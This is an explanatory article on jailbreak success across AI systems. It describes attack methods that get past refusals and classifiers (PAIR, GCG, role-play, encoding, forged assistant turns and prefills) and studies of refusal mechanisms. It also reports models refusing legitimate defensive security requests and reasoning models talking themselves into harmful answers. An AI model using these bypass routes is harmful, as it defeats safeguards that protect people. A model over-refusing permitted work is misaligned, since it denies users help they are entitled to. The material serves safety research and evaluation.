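# Why the same jailbreak succeeds on one AI system and fails on another: safety training, conversation history and safety classifiers

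## What has to happen for a jailbreak to succeed?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, written to get a language model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The same jailbreak may get a detailed answer from one AI system and fail on another. It may fail because the model refuses, or because a separate program stops the exchange when the model would have answered. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the parts of a chat system.

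A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained further so that the continuation reads as an assistant's reply. Part of that training teaches it to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. Its alignment policy is the set of rules on what it should refuse or answer, together with the behaviour that training on those rules produced. The same training also rewards the model for following instructions, which can conflict with refusing. *Explained*, Kumari's 2026 article for Business Standard, describes jailbreaks as attempts to exploit that conflict. Some attacks present a restricted request as role-play or hide it in coded language, odd spellings or translation. Others start with harmless questions and escalate over several turns, or fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant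 complying.

A chat model ordinarily retains nothing between replies. For each reply, the surrounding software assembles a new text for the model to work from, called the conversation state. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, followed by the user's earlier messages, the model's own replies, the results of any tools it has used, and sometimes a summary of all these.

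A model may have safety classifiers around it that flag harmful inputs or outputs. A safety classifier is either a separate model or a detector that uses the target model's internal activations. Fortune (2025) compares classifiers to extra security gates in front of the main model, which fits the ones that check inputs. Output classifiers check the answer, and some designs check the question and answer together. Each classifier acts above a threshold, called its operating point. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Developers treat classifiers as an addition to training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment.

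Finally, a person or, increasingly, another language model has to judge whether the attack worked. Judges differ in what they count as a success, so two of them may disagree about the same response. For this reason, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used automated judges on two human-labelled datasets. *JailMeter* (2026) finds that some studies score how toxic a response is, while others score how harmful it is. A response can sound alarming but be useless to anyone who wants to act on it, so *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) scores the answer's accuracy and substance.

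### Open weights, programming interfaces and consumer products

The target model is the language model alone. The deployed system is that model together with its system prompt, classifiers, conversation handling and account checks. How many of these other parts are present depends largely on how people access the model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own machine. Its training is then the only safeguard, unless the person running it adds others. OpenAI has released an open classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, for developers who want to add one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that the classifier returns a decision under a given policy, along with its reasoning, and that the developer chooses what to do with the decision. David Krueger of the research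 institute Mila told Fortune that open classifiers help attackers as well as defenders, since an attacker can study them for weak spots. The person running an open-weight model also controls every word of the conversation state, including the system prompt and the replies that the model supposedly gave earlier.

A programming interface, or API, lets a developer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider keeps the weights and runs the classifiers, but the caller still writes most of the history. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation with each request. The caller may write the earlier assistant turns instead of returning what Claude, Anthropic's model, produced. Developers have ordinary uses for this, but it means the history can contain a compliant answer that the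 model never gave. Claude models up to version 4.5 also let the caller write the opening words of the reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. The interface returns an error if the caller sends a prefill to any later Claude model.

The classifiers that screen an API request depend on the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, classifiers can decline requests to Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several others, and the caller can usually still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model. An attack that a classifier stops may therefore reach another model with different training. Providers also monitor accounts. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and sends an error and a warning email to an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, the organisation loses access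 to the model. If the developer assigns each end user a stable identifier, OpenAI can block the individual user instead.

In a consumer product such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, the company usually keeps the history and supplies the system prompt, and the user writes only their own messages. But when automatic model switching is off, Anthropic lets users edit and retry a message that a classifier has blocked, or send it to a less capable model. The classifiers may be the same as those on the API. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, and in all three a failed check can lead to the content being withheld.

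### The chain of conditions

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the deployed system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The first filter checks the prompt, the model answers, and the second filter checks the answer. By the paper's definition, an attack succeeds only if the prompt and the answer both pass their filters and a judge then finds that the answer serves the attack's harmful goal.

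One can turn that definition into a chain of probabilities for a single attempt. Let *I* stand for the event that the input passes the classifier, *A* for the event that the model answers instead of refusing, *O* for the event that the output passes, and *H* for the event that the answer is both harmful and useful. Then

P(success) = P(*I*) × P(*A* | *I*) × P(*O* | *I*, *A*) × P(*H* | *I*, *A*, *O*)

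where the upright bar means "given that". Every term also depends on the conversation state, which the formula omits for brevity. A system without an input classifier simply has P(*I*) = 1, and likewise for the output. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any system in which success requires all four events. Its force lies in what stands to the right of the bars.

Whether the model answers depends partly on which inputs the classifier lets through. The classifier blocks inputs it flags as suspicious, so the ones that reach the model are not a representative sample of what the attacker sent. If the model learned to refuse based on much the same signs, the remaining inputs are the ones it is most likely to answer. But if they got through because heavy disguise hid their meaning, the model may also misread them or answer some harmless question instead. After ten turns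 of preparation, the model may answer a request that it would refuse in an opening message.

An outright recipe is easier for an output classifier to detect than a vague or hedged answer. The wording of the input can matter again at this stage. The baseline in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the question. A disguise that carries over from the question into the answer may therefore mislead the classifier about both.

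The last term is the easiest to overlook. Answers that get past an output classifier tend to be milder than the ones it blocks, and therefore often less useful. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, since a model that has to decode a puzzle or stay inside a story has less capacity left to get the substance right. A weak model may fail to give a useful answer even without safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

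Whether a jailbroken answer counts as useful depends on what it is compared with. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had eight target questions and compared the answers with those of an undefended model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in over 1,700 hours of attacks, no single attack obtained comparable detail on all eight. This is a demanding standard, since an attack that managed seven would not meet it. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a different comparison for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools provide. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. A judge who adopts either standard will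 record a lower *H* than one who only asks whether the model refused.

Real systems depart slightly from this chain. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes output classifiers that end a response midway, so the user may already have part of it, and a judge has to assess that part. OpenAI sometimes delays the stream until its checks have finished, in which case the user sees none of a response that fails. Stopping a response can also affect the next attempt. Anthropic's 2025 instructions told developers to remove or update the refused turn before continuing the conversation, which changes the history the model works from. The chain also describes only one attempt, and an attacker who can keep trying has better odds.

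One therefore cannot find the overall success rate by measuring the parts separately and multiplying the results. Xin and colleagues report the attack success rate for the model without filters and the pass rate, which is the share of all attack attempts that neither filter stage detected. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes the prompts, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o was 54% and the pass rate with Meta's LlamaGuard was 48%. Multiplying these gives 26%, but the two figures alone show only that between 2% and 48% of attempts both worked on the model and got past LlamaGuard. The true share depends on how many of the attempts that got past LlamaGuard were ones that had worked on the model.

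### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. System X has a fairly compliant model with classifiers on its input and output, while System Y has a stricter model and no classifiers. An attacker tries the same attack on both systems, with the same set of harmful requests, then rewords it and tries again on X.

| | Input passes | Model answers | Output passes | Harmful and useful | Success |
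|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.034 |
| System Y | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| System X, reworded attack | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.013 |

Of 1,000 attempts on X, 600 pass the input classifier and the model answers 420 of them. The output classifier lets 42 of the answers through, and about 34 of those are useful to the attacker. On Y, the model's refusals are the only safeguard. The model refuses 700 of the 1,000 attempts and answers the other 300, and 240 of those answers are useful to the attacker.

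With the rewording, 95% of the prompts now pass the input classifier, but they are also harder for the model to understand. It answers half as often and its answers are half as useful, so the success rate falls to 0.013. If only the pass rate had changed, the success rate would have risen to 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.80, or about 0.053.

This dependence of one factor's effect on the state of the others is called coupling. It means that nobody can work out the total effect by multiplying or adding effects measured separately. Coupling can even reverse the direction of a change. Suppose the reworded attack also produced answers that the output classifier found harder to recognise, so that half of them passed instead of a tenth. Success would then be 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 0.067, twice the original figure. With these numbers, the rewording raises the success rate once the output classifier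 passes more than about a quarter of the answers. It never does so on System Y, which has no input classifier to get past. If compliance and usefulness each halve there too, success drops from 0.24 to 0.06.

Real attacks show at least the general pattern. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection but performed worse overall. They also suggest that the attacks that succeed on harder-to-break models (two of Meta's Llama models in their tests) are stealthier, which leads to higher pass rates. This second finding is less secure, because their pass rates include attempts that the model refused, and a refusal gives an output filter little to catch. A stricter model would therefore have a higher pass rate even if the successful attacks on it were no stealthier.

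### Model results and system results

If X had no classifiers, the attacker would receive all 420 answers that the model gave to inputs that weren't blocked. If 80% of those answers are harmful and useful, the same share as among the few that reached the attacker before, the attack succeeds 336 times, even if the model refuses all 400 inputs that the classifier used to block. The attack still succeeds 240 times on Y. So model X is easier to jailbreak than model Y, but system X is safer against this attack than system Y. The first finding is a model result, which describes the target model without classifiers, and the second is a system result, which holds for one particular combination of model, history, classifiers and settings.

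Much of the published evidence comes from tests of the model alone. Xin and colleagues criticise earlier jailbreak evaluations in general for this, and some testers acknowledge it themselves. Cisco notes that the OpenAI open-weight models it attacked had no output filtering, rate limits or other production safeguards, and that its findings therefore reflect the behaviour of the models themselves. Such a test is enough for a company that plans to run the bare model, but it is much weaker evidence about a commercial service that runs a similar model behind classifiers.

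"Easier to jailbreak" is also ambiguous because models differ in how safe they are before any attack. A model that already answers many harmful requests when asked plainly has less safety to lose, so its relative decline under attack may be smaller than that of a model with a stronger baseline. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats baseline safety and jailbreak robustness as separate properties. The worked example compares final success rates, and ranking the systems by decline could give a different order.

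Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that keep it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic states that in the previous pair, Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests and Mythos 5 does not. It expects the two to be similarly aligned because they share the same underlying model. If a jailbreak works on Mythos 5 but fails on Fable 5, the likely reason is therefore the classifiers rather than a difference in what the model learned to refuse.

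Users can easily mistake a classifier's block for a refusal by the model. On Anthropic's API, both return the stop reason "refusal", and according to Anthropic the caller has to read another field to learn which classifier, if any, acted. A tester who doesn't read that field will attribute some of the classifiers' blocks to the model's training.

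## How does safety training decide what a model refuses?

Two models may treat the same request differently because their developers wrote different rules, or because training made one model follow the same rules more reliably. A tester can't tell these causes apart without knowing what each developer intended. For example, when a model explains how to exploit a software flaw, its training has failed if the developer wanted a refusal, but it is working as intended if it was built for security professionals.

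### What the written policies forbid

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public, formal framework for how its models should behave, and the company uses it in both training and evaluation (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). When OpenAI revised an earlier version, it intended the section "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason its models should have for refusing.

Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity uses that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 should and shouldn't block. The list shows where the company draws the line, but not what the model itself learned to refuse, since Anthropic counts safety training as a separate layer. It has four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as fixing known flaws. "Dual use" means that the same help can serve attackers and defenders. OpenAI also says that defensive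 and offensive cybersecurity work often rely on the same methods.

Anthropic classes exploit development, or writing code that takes advantage of a flaw, as high-risk dual use. It accepts that security professionals do this daily, and that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who does the work and with what authorisation. It expects to block such requests to Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The classifiers around Opus and Sonnet models also block high-risk dual use, but users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

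OpenAI also reserves this work for vetted users, through its Daybreak programme. Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level guardrails, but OpenAI says the model still refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. The company therefore trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less, for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 with guardrails completed 1.5% of them and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* gives 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access, which removes the guardrails.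 Removing them made almost no difference, so on this test the model's own training seems to account for nearly all the refusals. Further training of the same underlying model then removed most of them. The gap between 2% and 95% reflects what OpenAI wanted each model to do, and the test didn't measure how well either would resist a jailbreak.

### What each kind of training rewards

After a developer decides what a model should refuse, it has to train the model to follow those rules. Developers combine several training methods, and each rewards something slightly different from following the policy.

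The simplest is refusal training. The developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce those refusals. For a request *x* and a refusal made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ (a token is a word or a piece of one), training maximises

Σₜ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

which adds up the log-probability of each token given the request and the tokens before it. This rewards the model for imitating the examples. The rule behind the examples appears nowhere in the sum, so the model may simply learn to refuse whatever resembles the training requests. That leaves it exposed to attacks that change how a request looks without changing what it asks, such as translation, encoding or odd spellings. Every example also refuses from the first token. An attack that gets the reply to open with agreement therefore puts the model in a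 position that the examples never covered.

In preference optimisation, people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and training moves the model towards the better one. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ( β [ log P(*y*⁺ | *x*)/P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)/P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred reply, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, P₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula's value falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. Comparisons usually cover helpfulness as well as harm, so the model learns a trade-off between the two. An attacker can exploit this trade-off by making refusal look like the worse reply, for instance with a role-play that a refusal would interrupt. According to earlier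 work cited in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026), DPO also does not remove the model's harmful knowledge.

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can learn to apply the policy itself. The developer trains it on reasoning that refers to the relevant rule, then uses a grader with access to the policy to reward replies that answer or refuse as the policy requires. Disguising a request should work less well against such a model, because it can decode the request before judging it. But its decision still depends on facts the user supplies, so a false claim of authorisation can lead it to the wrong conclusion even when its reasoning is sound. A long chain of reasoning also gives the model more chances to find an excuse to answer.

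Training for safe partial answers rewards the model for what its reply contains rather than for how it judges the request. The grader scores helpfulness and penalises harmful detail, so the model can explain in general how a type of attack works and leave out the working code. Attackers gain less by hiding their purpose, because the penalty for harmful detail is the same whatever reason they give. This method is weakest when no single reply contains the harm. An attacker can ask for harmless-looking pieces and put them together, or ask for slightly more detail each time.

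These weaknesses follow from what each method rewards, but finished models combine methods, so a model's weak points can't be predicted from the name of its training alone. The choice of training still affects which attacks work. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained open Qwen3 models of three sizes with several safety methods and then attacked them. One method, SafeChain, reduced the success rate of PAIR, the attack in which a second model writes the prompts, at every size. On the largest model, the rate fell from 80% to 71%. But GCG, which automatically searches for a string of characters that pushes the model towards compliance, became more successful at every size, rising from 23% to 34% on the largest. Each rise was only 10 or 11 points, which could be chance in a single model but is less likely to be chance in all three.

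### Early explanations of why refusals fail

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that researchers still use for why jailbreaks work on safety-trained models. The first is competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing, as in role-play. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend further than its safety training, so it may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse, such as an encoded one.

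Arditi and colleagues looked inside the models in 2024. While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in that space. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal. If *a* stands for the activations and *r* for the direction, scaled to length one, then replacing *a* with

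*a* − (*a* · *r*) *r*

removes the direction, and the model stops refusing. Only someone with the weights can do this, so as an attack it threatens open-weight models. It also suggested that refusal depends on something narrow enough for a cleverly written prompt to disturb.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, an attacker who can write those tokens avoids most of the training's effect, so a system is easier to jailbreak when its API lets the caller write the start of the reply.

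### What later studies of activations found

Ball and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks work in the same way inside a model, using seven open models from 2023 and 2024, 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector" by comparing the activations at the end of a request with and without the jailbreak, then averaging the difference over 282 pairs. They subtracted each vector from the activations while the model answered previously successful jailbreaks of the same and other types.

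On the four more vulnerable models, between 0% and 14% of these attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector. With a random vector of the same size, 57% to 71% succeeded. The results were similar on three more strongly trained Llama models, but each was tested on only 37 to 50 attacks. Even the vector from GCG, which uses strings of characters that are meaningless to a reader, worked against jailbreaks written in plain English.

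Part of this is unsurprising, because if a jailbreak vector points away from refusal, subtracting it should push the model towards refusing, whatever the attack. Ball and colleagues also removed from each vector the component that separates harmful from harmless requests. On six of the seven models, the vectors then worked much worse, and 30% to 58% of attacks succeeded. Results for the seventh, MPT 7B, hardly changed. A weaker harmfulness signal is therefore the best candidate for the mechanism the jailbreaks share. But the altered vectors still worked better than random ones, so the jailbreaks must share something else too.

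How far an attack lowered the signal didn't predict whether it would succeed. Asking for the answer as a poem lowered the signal more than most other attacks, but worked only 30% to 63% of the time on the four vulnerable models. On Qwen1.5 14B, a role-play attack succeeded 96% of the time even though it lowered the signal less. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may detect the harm in such cases and still fail to refuse, which makes both of Wei's explanations relevant again.

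*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examined seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. From about the tenth layer of Llama-2-7b onwards, simple classifiers could use the model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with close to 99% accuracy. The classifiers labelled some attacks harmless at every layer, including DeepInception, which hides the request in a nested story. They labelled prompts from PAIR and from AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts by trial and selection, harmless in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

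He and colleagues also located one small component that pushes the reply towards refusal and another that pushes it towards agreement. They conclude that every attack weakens the refusal component and strengthens the agreement component, but their measurements don't fully support this. In the table, a value of 1 is the refusal component's strength on a plain harmful request, or the agreement component's strength on a plain harmless one.

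| Attack | Llama-2-7b, refusal | Llama-2-7b, agreement | Vicuna-7b, refusal | Vicuna-7b, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

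On Llama-2-7b, the GCG and PAIR attacks leave the refusal component at full strength and raise the agreement component to match it. ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and GPTFuzz weaken refusal considerably on Llama-2-7b but not at all on Vicuna-7b, a Llama model with further instruction tuning. He and colleagues found the two components in the same places in both models, so the extra training changed how the same attack affects the components without moving them.

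Some replies opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal component was strong during the opening words and then faded. This fits the finding of Qi and colleagues, but it also means that if safety training acts mainly on the opening, a model can refuse there and still comply a few sentences later. A judge that looks only for an apology at the start would count such a reply as a refusal.

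Both studies tested fairly small open models with single messages, so they can't show how a current commercial model represents harm or how refusal changes over a long conversation.

### Reasoning models that talk themselves out of refusing

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which offer another way to see where a refusal fails. Mao and colleagues gave such models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts. One automated judge decided whether the final reply was harmful, and another decided whether the model had identified the risk in its reasoning. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk and answered anyway, which they call self-jailbreak. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

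In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, depending on the model, the reasoning treated a warning as enough to make the answer acceptable. In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless, for instance by supposing that someone asking about bombs might be a student. In the rest, the prompt's contradictory logic confused the model.

Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal, which may not contradict Mao and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. Ball and colleagues measured activations at the end of the request, while Mao and colleagues judged text that the model wrote afterwards, and written reasoning need not reveal what caused the answer. The results from *JailbreakScope* are compatible with both accounts. DeepInception leaves the refusal component of Llama-2-7b almost inactive, whereas PAIR succeeds while that component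 is fully active. Self-jailbreak looks more like the PAIR case, and more like competing objectives than mismatched generalisation.

Teaching a model to identify more risks won't help much if it fails after identifying the risk. Mao and colleagues instead rewrote the faulty steps in the model's own reasoning and trained it on the corrected version. On the largest Qwen3 model, this reduced the PAIR jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 17%, while the average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8 to 84.9. SafeKey, an existing method, reduced PAIR's success rate further, to 10%, but lowered the reasoning average to 75.0. Mao and colleagues describe the original models as having no safety alignment, so the 80% figure may not hold for a model whose developer has already trained it to reason over a policy.

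### Refusals of legitimate requests

Training a model to refuse attackers can also make it refuse legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across frontier models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues measured the problem with 2,390 single-message conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of these requests, all of which were legitimate, while GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%.

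These three models date from 2024, and their reported refusal rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including warnings that something could be misused, so a full answer with a warning might count as a refusal. In a sample of 200 replies, the search counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. A model that habitually adds warnings would therefore look stricter than it is. The total of 291 refusals also implies that each model gave only about a third of the replies. Unless all three received the same requests, some of the difference in their refusal rates may come from the requests.

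The pattern of refusals suggests that the models were poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They most often refused requests for help with securing systems against attack (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%). Anthropic's 2026 list for Fable 5 classes both defensive configuration and malware reverse engineering as benign, so many of these refusals were errors by that later standard. Keywords alone predicted refusals poorly, though, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning.

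Claiming to have permission made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or claimed authorisation, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements, the first rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. This is frustrating for a defender, but it isn't unreasonable, because an attacker can make the same claim, and a model that accepted every such claim would be easier to jailbreak.

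Does Llama's 6.6% mean a weaker defence, then, or a better-drawn line? Refusals of legitimate requests can't settle this alone, because the answer depends on how many harmful requests the model refuses as well. Suppose that a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses above some threshold, and that the scores for legitimate and for harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves measures how well the model tells the two apart:

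*d* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of legitimate requests refused)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose also that the model with the 19.5% rate refuses 90% of harmful requests, a figure invented for illustration. Then *d* is about 2.14. A model with the 6.6% rate and the same *d* would refuse about 74% of harmful requests. It would be more permissive but equally good at telling them apart. If it refused 85%, it would have the better-drawn line, and if it refused 60%, it would be worse at telling them apart as well as more permissive. The harmful requests would have to include jailbreaks, since a model may recognise a plain request and miss a disguised one.

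Even then, the two developers would have to agree on which requests are harmful. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers almost every request that should be refused under GPT-5.6 Sol's policy, because its own policy allows it to. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only through Daybreak, where, according to The Next Web, access depends on identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations. Those checks give OpenAI evidence about who is asking, which a model cannot get from a user's claim in the prompt.

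## Why does an attack that works on one model fail on another?

Safety training differs between models, so an attack that gets past one model's refusals may not get past another's. Researchers measure the difference in two ways. They can run the same attack method on each model, so that it writes new prompts each time. To measure transfer, they have to take the prompts developed on one model, the source, and send them unchanged to another.

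*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, did both. It first tested 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for five of the methods on five of the models.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 96 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 5 |
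| ReNeLLM | 82 | 0 | 86.5 | 68.5 | 79.5 |
| PAIR | 51 | 47.5 | 54 | 16.5 | 14 |
| CipherChat | 14 | 13 | 40 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| MultiJail | 35 | 18 | 21 | 2 | 17 |

LLM-Adaptive, which searches for a prompt that makes the reply open with agreement, succeeds from 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The ranking of models also changes from one attack to the next. PAIR works far more often on Qwen2.5-Max than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside an ordinary task, works on Claude 79.5% of the time and never on Qwen2.5-Max. An average over attacks therefore hides the fact that a model can be robust to one attack and weak against another.

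To measure how widely an attack works, Xu and colleagues take its success rate αᵢ on each model *i* and calculate

Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

With ten models, the score is 0.10 if an attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, because almost all its successes come from six models. ActorBreaker, which approaches the request over several turns, scores 0.11.

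Part of any difference between two models is due to chance, because a chat model normally picks its words partly at random. If a prompt works 30% of the time on each of two models and a tester tries it once on each, the results will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the models are equally vulnerable. Attack methods that rewrite their prompts each time add more variation. When Xu and colleagues had each method write ten prompts for each of 12 questions, the standard deviation of the results averaged 0.44 for ReNeLLM, close to the maximum of 0.5 for yes-or-no outcomes, and 0.03 for LLM-Adaptive.

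### Strength and similarity

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the most systematic study of transfer. It tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers applied 33 types of attack to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model.

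An automated judge gave each reply a score *J* from 0, for a safe or irrelevant reply, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one. For a request *p* and the replies *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ to its jailbreak version, Angell and colleagues define

strength = (1/10) Σⱼ *J*(*p*, *r*ⱼ)

success = maxⱼ *J*(*p*, *r*ⱼ)

Strength is a prompt's average score over ten tries, and success is its highest score. Success can make a prompt look more reliable than it is, because a prompt with a 10% chance of working on each try has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten. The choice of measure matters because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

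Their hypothesis was that a jailbreak exploits the way a model represents its input, so it should also work on a model that represents inputs similarly. To measure similarity, they gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the complete sets of such neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

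|*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|

or the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. A similarity of 0.28 means that the models agree on about 44 of the 100 neighbours on average, whereas chance would produce about one. Harmless prompts keep the measure from simply recording whether two models refuse the same things. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, however, so the relationship may look somewhat weaker on new models.

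They then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as success. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

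This AUROC is easy to misread as a transfer rate. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 prompts are strong on the source, but only the strongest 100 succeed on the target. The AUROC is 1, yet only 5% of the strong prompts transfer. If 90% of prompts succeed on the target regardless of their strength on the source, the AUROC is 0.5, yet 90% of the strong prompts transfer. The AUROC can also be high without any shared weakness in how the models process attacks, because some of the 313 requests may be mild enough for almost any model to answer.

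The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer, which leaves 190 distinct results and hides whether prompts transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones than the other way. Similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction, because no pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, while some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, and they form 15 pairs, four of which join models from the same family.

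### Making two models more alike

Similar models often share a developer, training data and safety training, so the correlation alone can't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues tested this by changing how similar the models were. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In three pairs of models from different families, the source model was the student and the target model was the teacher. The student was trained only on the teacher's replies to harmless instructions and on its own earlier refusals, so that it would keep refusing harmful requests.

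After distillation, the similarity between Gemma-2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5 14B, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Prompts that were strong on the student now succeeded more on the teacher, in all three pairs and at every strength threshold tested. The teacher and the set of prompts had not changed, so the student must have become a better predictor of which prompts work on the teacher. New attacks developed on the distilled students also transferred better than those developed on the original students.

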